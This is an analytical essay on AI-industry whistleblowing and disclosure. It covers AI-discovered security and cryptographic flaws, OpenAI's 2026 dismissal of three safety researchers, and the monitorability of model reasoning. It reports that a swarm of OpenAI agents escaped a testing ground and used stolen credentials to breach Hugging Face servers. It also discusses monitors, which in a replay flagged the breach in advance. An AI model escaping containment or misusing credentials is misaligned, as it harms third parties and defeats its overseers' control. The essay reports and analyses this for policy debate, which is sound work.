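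Bostrom and colleagues also apply the unilateralist's curse to cases like this, where any member of a group can spoil a plan that needs everyone's cooperation. The Hacker News user didn't know that any rule against publishing applied, so a stricter rule would not have stopped them. They might have held back if they had asked the contact whether the news was public.

The damage was smaller than many people had feared. Whittaker writes that the embargo largely held and that no initial wave of mass hacking followed, though he thinks luck played a part because the flaws were hard to exploit. Attackers could learn from the catalogue numbers that two serious flaws existed, but not how to use them. This is some evidence that revealing a danger's existence does far less harm than revealing a method, even at a bad moment. The evidence is weaker because the fixes followed within about a day.

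The two years before the leak are just as relevant to the fourth principle. If a developer had gone public in 2024, that might have pushed the team to settle on a fix. But anyone can read PHP's code, so even a hint about which part was at fault would have narrowed an attacker's search. The safest useful warning would have been that the team had left a potentially serious memory problem unresolved for months.

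### The cryptography announcement

On 5 December, six weeks after the PHP leak, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. The companies said that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government promptly and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

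Anthropic had been much more open in July. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, and on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected any system in use, so publishing the details put nobody at immediate risk.

Organisations can act on the December statement without knowing which older algorithm is weak, by switching to the US government's newer post-quantum standards. The companies said the weaknesses do not affect those standards, and they are moving their own systems to them by mid-2027.

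The silence about the size of the danger caused more trouble. On 2 December three federal bodies, including the National Security Agency, said that the discoveries posed no immediate and widespread threat. The same day, the agency separately called them "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two notices, and that the companies' statement did not settle whether the mathematics behind bitcoin's signatures was affected. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that the conflicting warnings unsettled markets. The public had to take the word of companies and officials that there was no immediate danger.

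Keeping a method secret may also give defenders less time than it used to. Calif and OpenAI reported the same PHP fault on the same day, and two AI companies separately found weaknesses in widely used cryptography within months of each other. Attackers with similar models could find such flaws too. The companies evidently expect this, since they point out that laboratories outside the United States are also doing such research. If a method will stay secret for only a year or so, defenders need that year to prepare, and they can't prepare unless someone warns them.

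Though made by companies, these announcements are a reasonable guide for an employee whose company stays silent. She could reveal about as much as Anthropic and OpenAI did, but the timing would be harder to get right. If she spoke before any official had worked out what people should do, she would alert attackers and give defenders little to act on. She should therefore tell the government first, unless the danger was immediate.

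### A separate limit for hazardous details

*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* accepts only that people should not release confidential information "unnecessarily". This limit depends on whether a warning needs the information, regardless of how much harm the information could do. It will usually still prevent people from publishing attack methods, because a warning seldom needs them. But suppose a company denies that its model is dangerous, and only a working demonstration would prove otherwise. An employee could then honestly say that she needed to publish the demonstration, even though it would be too dangerous to publish.

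The third principle has a wider gap because, as Saunders reads it, it requires secrecy only for information that would help a competitor. A list of prompts that defeats a model's safeguards may be very useful to a criminal but worthless to a competitor. An employee could publish it without trying any other process, and only the general limit on unnecessary release would restrict her.

A company could fix both problems by adding one exception to its pledge, for details that would substantially help someone cause serious harm. The pledge would not protect anyone who published such details, however useful they were as proof. The exception should cover methods but not findings. Otherwise, a company could call any bad result hazardous and punish the person who revealed it.

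AIWI's proposed law excludes classified information, but that would not be enough, because most attack methods that companies' own testers discover are not classified.

An employee whose proof is too dangerous to publish needs somewhere else to take it. In software, the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University passes reports of security flaws between researchers and developers, and its policy is to publish after 45 days even if the flaw hasn't been fixed. The independent organisation described in the letter's second principle could do the same for AI, and check demonstrations in private, if it had the expertise and secure enough systems.

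*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) suggests "narrowly scoped, non-public" whistleblowing as one way for countries to check that others are keeping to an agreement. Private reports suit that purpose because the recipient wants to catch violations. They work less well as an employee's only option, because an official who can't or won't act could leave the public uninformed indefinitely. An intermediary for AI should therefore be free to announce a finding without the company's permission.

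### The Eve case

Eve could safely publish (a), the finding, in general terms. She could say that the model gave serious help with cyberattacks and that the company left this out of its report, without naming the technique. Her report on day 0 privately notified the company, which has since had 30 days to strengthen its safeguards. If the model is already on sale, she should also warn a regulator before she publishes, because attackers may start probing it as soon as she does. She could publish an overall success rate from (b), the scores, but not a breakdown showing which techniques worked best. She should not publish (c), the test method, even if the company denies everything, and should show it only to a suitable authority or an expert allowed to see it. If she could not describe the finding without giving away the method, she should take all three to the authority and tell the public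 only that the company left a serious safety result out of its report.

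## What AI companies have promised and how OpenAI acted in 2026

An employee whose evidence is too dangerous to publish needs an outside expert she is allowed to show it to. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI let two outside organisations examine a serious security incident. On 1 October it dismissed three safety researchers, one of whom had been its technical contact for one of those organisations. None of the three is known to have made confidential information public, but the dispute shows how much it matters what a company has promised its staff, and how clearly.

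### What the companies have published

OpenAI published its Raising Concerns Policy in 2024 and expanded it in January 2026. According to AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, the policy explains how staff can raise concerns, prohibits retaliation against those who do, and confirms their right to report to government agencies such as the Securities and Exchange Commission.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, grades companies in its AI Safety Index. One category covers whether a company has said that its confidentiality and non-disparagement agreements do not prevent safety-related whistleblowing. AIWI gives the position as of January 2026:

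| Company | Had it published its full whistleblowing policy? | Marks out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No, but it had shared details and promised to publish | 10 |
| OpenAI | Yes | 7 |
| Google | No | 7 |
| Meta | No | 0 |
| xAI | No | 0 |

AIWI gives no score for Microsoft. A zero means that a company has disclosed no such protection, though it may have one that only its staff can read. The scores also measure what companies say, which is a poor guide to how they will treat a particular employee.

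California's SB 53 now requires large developers to run an anonymous internal channel, which is part of what the letter's second principle requested. The companies' own policies matter most for disclosures the law doesn't cover, which in California are those an employee makes to a private organisation or the press.

AIWI finds three main weaknesses in OpenAI's policy. The ban on retaliation may be a voluntary commitment that employees can't enforce. OpenAI hasn't ruled out using lawyer–client privilege to keep its internal investigations out of court, so an employee who sued over her dismissal might never see the records that explained it. The policy also leaves unclear how separate the people who handle reports are from the legal department, human resources and senior executives. Leopold Aschenbrenner's account of his formal warning from human resources suggests why that separation matters.

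AIWI describes the policy as protecting reports within the company and to the government. An employee who took an ignored report to a newspaper would also need the protection that the fourth principle calls for.

Anthropic may have gone further. It earned full marks for stating explicitly that its agreements can't prevent safety-related whistleblowing. If "whistleblowing" includes going to the press after other routes have failed, Anthropic has accepted a good part of the fourth principle. If it means only reports protected by law, the statement adds little, because SB 53 already prevents companies from enforcing contracts against those reports. Anthropic could clarify this by listing who may receive a report.

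Anthropic has been clearer about whether former employees may criticise it. In July 2024 Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, wrote on LessWrong that the company had been removing non-disparagement terms from its severance agreements since 1 June. He said that people who had already signed such terms could say that they had, and that Anthropic would not enforce them. This meets much of the letter's first principle, but it does not release anyone from confidentiality obligations.

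### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, several AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of four commitments that President Trump called "morally binding". Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, signed for the company two days before it dismissed the three researchers. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, a commentary by Koch, Alex Turner and Amber Scorah (2026), lists working with an independent external auditor or evaluator as one of the commitments.

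An auditor learns much more if employees can answer its questions and volunteer information without first getting a manager's approval. Companies could give employees that freedom in their agreements with auditors. Otherwise, a company could honour its commitment to hire an auditor and still dismiss someone for being too frank with it.

### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing ground. The agents had used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, to get information for a task. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) describes the incident as the start of a wider controversy about rogue agents. Koch and his co-authors point out that OpenAI disclosed it only after Hugging Face had announced the breach.

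OpenAI asked METR, the AI testing organisation, to investigate, and gave access to Redwood Research, another safety group. Nolan reports that the access lasted six days. A letter to OpenAI from the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026), citing The New York Times, says the company dictated the terms of the audit and allowed data from only one week of the agents' operation. It argues that the operation may have been broader than OpenAI admitted, and mentions nearly 20,000 posts that researchers discovered afterwards.

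METR called its work a "brief independent investigation" in the title of its 26 August report, which a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar cites. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, had led dozens of members of Congress in asking OpenAI for information, including its logs of the incident. On 2 September he said that he was "deeply concerned about the limited scope" of the investigation and that OpenAI had not released the logs (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026).

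An evaluator that sees only what the company selects can't easily tell what is missing, so it depends heavily on its contacts at the company, who need to know how much they may say. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher, was OpenAI's technical contact for METR. He and his colleagues say OpenAI was still writing its rules for this kind of work during the investigation.

### Three dismissals

On 1 September the news site The Information published an article about a design that reportedly improved the performance of Astra, a new OpenAI model, but made its reasoning harder for people to follow. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers can read it to catch a model planning something it shouldn't. They call a model "monitorable" if this works well. Korbak and a colleague, Mikita Balesni, studied monitorability at OpenAI.

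OpenAI treated the article as a possible leak and looked for the source. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), summarising reporting by The Wall Street Journal, says that in September the company's security team called in Korbak, Balesni and Jasmine Wang, a programme manager on the safety team. It asked them to unlock their personal phones and then show their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. OpenAI suspected them of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, who then worked at Redwood Research.

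*OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company found that the chats with Greenblatt used disappearing messages. Someone leaking secrets or anyone careful about security might choose that setting. The setting also makes it harder for either side to prove what the messages contained.

OpenAI had some reason to worry about leaks. The dismissals followed the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging an executive meeting room.

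When the news broke on 1 October, OpenAI said that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that the company later cited a pattern of misconduct and a number of violations but gave no specifics. OpenAI did not connect the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident. On 9 October it said publicly that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", as ABC News reports, and that its work required a high degree of trust.

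The three researchers say OpenAI gave them three different reasons. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him verbally, not in writing, that it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he added. Balesni says OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. Wang says the company's complaint was that she had accessed an executive's email.

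Wang's case may therefore not have involved outside organisations, although early reports treated all three cases alike. OpenAI's first statement to The Wall Street Journal mentioned "accessing and handling" sensitive information, which would fit a complaint about email as well as one about sharing.

### The researchers' reply

On 8 October Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. They deny that they were the source for The Information and say they don't know who was. They also say they had no motive, because the article undermined their efforts to get AI companies to agree on limits to models that people can't monitor.

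They write that they do not believe their dealings with outsiders ever went beyond "the mandates of our jobs". They say Korbak tried to follow OpenAI's policies at the time during an unprecedented investigation. Balesni was working on an agreement between companies to keep models monitorable. He says he discussed the work with board members and senior executives, checked in with his managers, and removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

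Wang says OpenAI had given her access to the executive's inbox for recruiting, and that the IT department failed to remove it when she asked, after she no longer needed it. According to Wang, the executive's messages appeared alongside her own, and when she opened a sensitive one by accident, she told the executive within minutes. If her account is accurate, dismissal looks very harsh. OpenAI has not publicly responded to it in any detail.

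Korbak and colleagues ended by asking OpenAI to go ahead with placing outside auditors inside the company, to keep its most advanced models monitorable, and to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. They said Sam Altman had publicly committed to the first of these on 12 September. Koch and his co-authors quote Altman as saying that day that giving evaluators "employee-like access" was "a great idea". That is encouraging, but it leaves a company plenty of room to decide later how much access it meant.

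The strongest argument in the researchers' letter is that if conduct that was normal in September justified dismissal in October, nobody still at OpenAI can tell what the rules allow. OpenAI says its policies were clear. It could support that claim by publishing the rules that applied to staff working with METR, and doing so should reveal nothing about its models.

### What outsiders still don't know

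OpenAI's critics quickly described the three as whistleblowers. Casar did so within days, before anyone outside the company could say what they had shared. On 29 October, he and 19 other House Democrats wrote to Altman about "apparent whistleblowers" and asked him to answer 11 sets of questions by 13 November. They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. They also wanted Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information.

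Published descriptions of the information differ. Nolan cites a Bloomberg report that at least some of it concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure, while the Wall Street Journal's account, as summarised by Free Press Journal, mentions the design of its models. Either could easily be a trade secret. But a model's design can also make it dangerous, for example by stopping people from reading its reasoning.

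Constantin reports that the researchers say they never shared OpenAI's confidential information with anyone outside the company. Taken literally, this is hard to reconcile with Korbak's job, since METR could hardly have investigated the incident without confidential information. The researchers presumably mean that they shared nothing without authorization. The dispute may then be about what Korbak was authorized to share, and OpenAI's rules and his instructions would be better evidence of that than the content of any chat.

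It would also help to know what METR heard. If Korbak only told it things relevant to the investigation that OpenAI would have preferred to withhold, firing him would seriously damage independent auditing. But if somebody gave Greenblatt a description of an unreleased design unrelated to any danger, most companies would fire that person, and few supporters of whistleblowers would object.

Koch and his co-authors, who work with AI whistleblowers, think the contradiction is already plain. They write that OpenAI "promised to share information with evaluators", then reportedly dismissed people for allegedly doing so. They conclude this too quickly. A company can invite an auditor in without letting every employee decide what the auditor sees, just as a firm can open its books to an accountant without expecting staff to send extra files. Still, a company that forbids employees to contact an auditor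 themselves needs to give them another way to report that the auditor is missing something important.

### Measured against the letter of 2024

The fourth principle would probably not have protected the three researchers even if OpenAI had adopted it. The researchers say they made no unauthorised disclosure, in which case they did not need its protection. OpenAI says they gave sensitive information to outsiders privately, but the principle covers people who share it publicly.

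The second principle is more relevant because it asks companies to let employees take concerns to an independent organisation with suitable expertise. METR has the expertise, but OpenAI chose it, limited its access and asked it to examine one incident. The signatories wanted an organisation that any employee could approach anonymously about any risk. Korbak, by contrast, spoke to METR in his own name and on the company's behalf.

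Greenblatt was even less like the organisation described in the letter. He was an individual researcher whom employees could message, and OpenAI had given his group brief access. He may have given employees excellent advice, but no agreement protected them when they asked for it or required him to keep what they told him secret.

Companies could solve much of this by agreeing in writing what employees may tell an approved evaluator. In Britain such an agreement could have legal force, because a report to the evaluator would then count as a report to the employer. American law has no general equivalent. Without a written agreement, an employee who wants an expert's opinion has to guess whether her employer will treat the request as a leak.

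OpenAI faced the same question in 2024, when it dismissed Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. By his account, he had shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. He too had raised safety concerns inside the company and disputed the official reason for his dismissal. Two episodes do not establish a policy of punishing critics, but OpenAI had more than two years after the first one to make its rules on sharing information with outside experts unmistakable.

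California's SB 53 might still protect the three for what they said inside OpenAI. All three worked on safety, so a court might well treat them as covered employees. If they had told a manager with power to act about a violation of law, or about a specific danger that met SB 53's threshold, that report would be protected even if their outside conversations were not. Free Press Journal says they had campaigned within OpenAI for AI systems to stay open to outside scrutiny, but general campaigning for openness would probably not count as such a report.

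The episode partly supports both sides of the argument about trust. Joshua Achiam had predicted that companies would stop including safety staff if they feared leaks, and OpenAI did cite a loss of trust when it removed three of them. But OpenAI had not pledged to protect public disclosure, so withholding the fourth principle did not preserve the trust Achiam wanted to protect. Korbak and colleagues say their former coworkers are now afraid to speak. They are not neutral, but being asked to unlock a personal phone would make most people more careful about whom they message.

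### The warning before the breach

A less publicised part of the story fits the fourth principle better. Months before the Hugging Face breach, two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives answered that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time. Constantin takes this account from the House Democrats' letter, which cites The New York Times.

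The two employees raised a specific risk internally, as companies usually ask, and got an answer that did not deal with the problem. But they had gone to executives, not through the anonymous process that the signatories had in mind. If OpenAI had no adequate process, the principle would have let them go public immediately. If it had one, they would have had to use it first, and could then have faced the unresolved question of whether a reasoned refusal counts as failure.

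Later evidence suggests they were right to worry. In late October OpenAI said that when it replayed the incident, its new monitors flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead, which would have been enough time to shut the agents down. A replay is easier than a live incident, though, because the engineers who build the monitors already know what happened.

A public warning in the spring might not have prevented the breach. OpenAI could have denied the problem, or promised improvements and taken months to make them. But the employees could have given the warning in one sentence, without revealing a trade secret or telling an attacker much. The warning would probably have given customers and regulators a reason to ask about monitoring before July, though it would also have exposed the two employees to dismissal.

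According to the House Democrats, OpenAI's reply of 31 August to Casar's first letter did not mention the two warnings. They learned of the warnings from a newspaper. Publishing confidential information can thus inform lawmakers when an official request can't, since they could not have asked about warnings they had never heard of.

### Warnings without confidential information

Some AI employees have publicly shared only their opinions. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and said that the people building AI "earnestly believe it could kill us all". A senior colleague publicly agreed (Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman, 2026, *‘Gambling with our lives’*).

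The reported warning was an opinion about the industry, which an ordinary confidentiality agreement does not forbid. The warning carries weight because Coxon had worked among the people whose beliefs it described. The senior colleague's agreement made it more credible, since a company can't easily dismiss a former employee as ill-informed when one of its own senior staff shares the concern.

Large numbers of employees can have a similar effect. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. They warned that AI might advance faster than people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, and said that society might need the option to buy time. According to Korbak and colleagues, 394 of the signatories were from OpenAI. Two years earlier, no current OpenAI employee had signed the right-to-warn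 letter by name.

OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the July letter. Their support may help bring about an agreement to slow down, which no single company wants to do alone. But a company can endorse a general warning that AI is dangerous without admitting that it has done anything wrong, and an opinion about the next decade gives even a sympathetic regulator nothing to investigate.

An organization has to respond more specifically when a disclosure is specific. The US government restored its air marshals' missions within a day of Robert MacLean's disclosure because he had named a decision that it could reverse. If he had said only that the agency took too many risks with passengers' lives, its press office could have replied that safety was its highest priority. Coxon's warning can change how people think about AI companies, but it doesn't identify a test to repeat or a safeguard to repair.

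The Information's article about Astra shows that specific information can also do damage. It drew attention to a real problem, and Koch and his co-authors note that OpenAI acknowledges in its white paper on GPT-6 Astra that the model is harder to monitor. But Korbak and colleagues say the article set back their attempt to agree on limits between companies. They don't explain how, though telling competitors that a less readable design performs better could well encourage them to copy it. An employee who wanted to warn the public could have said that the new model's reasoning was becoming harder to read, without revealing the design or its advantage.
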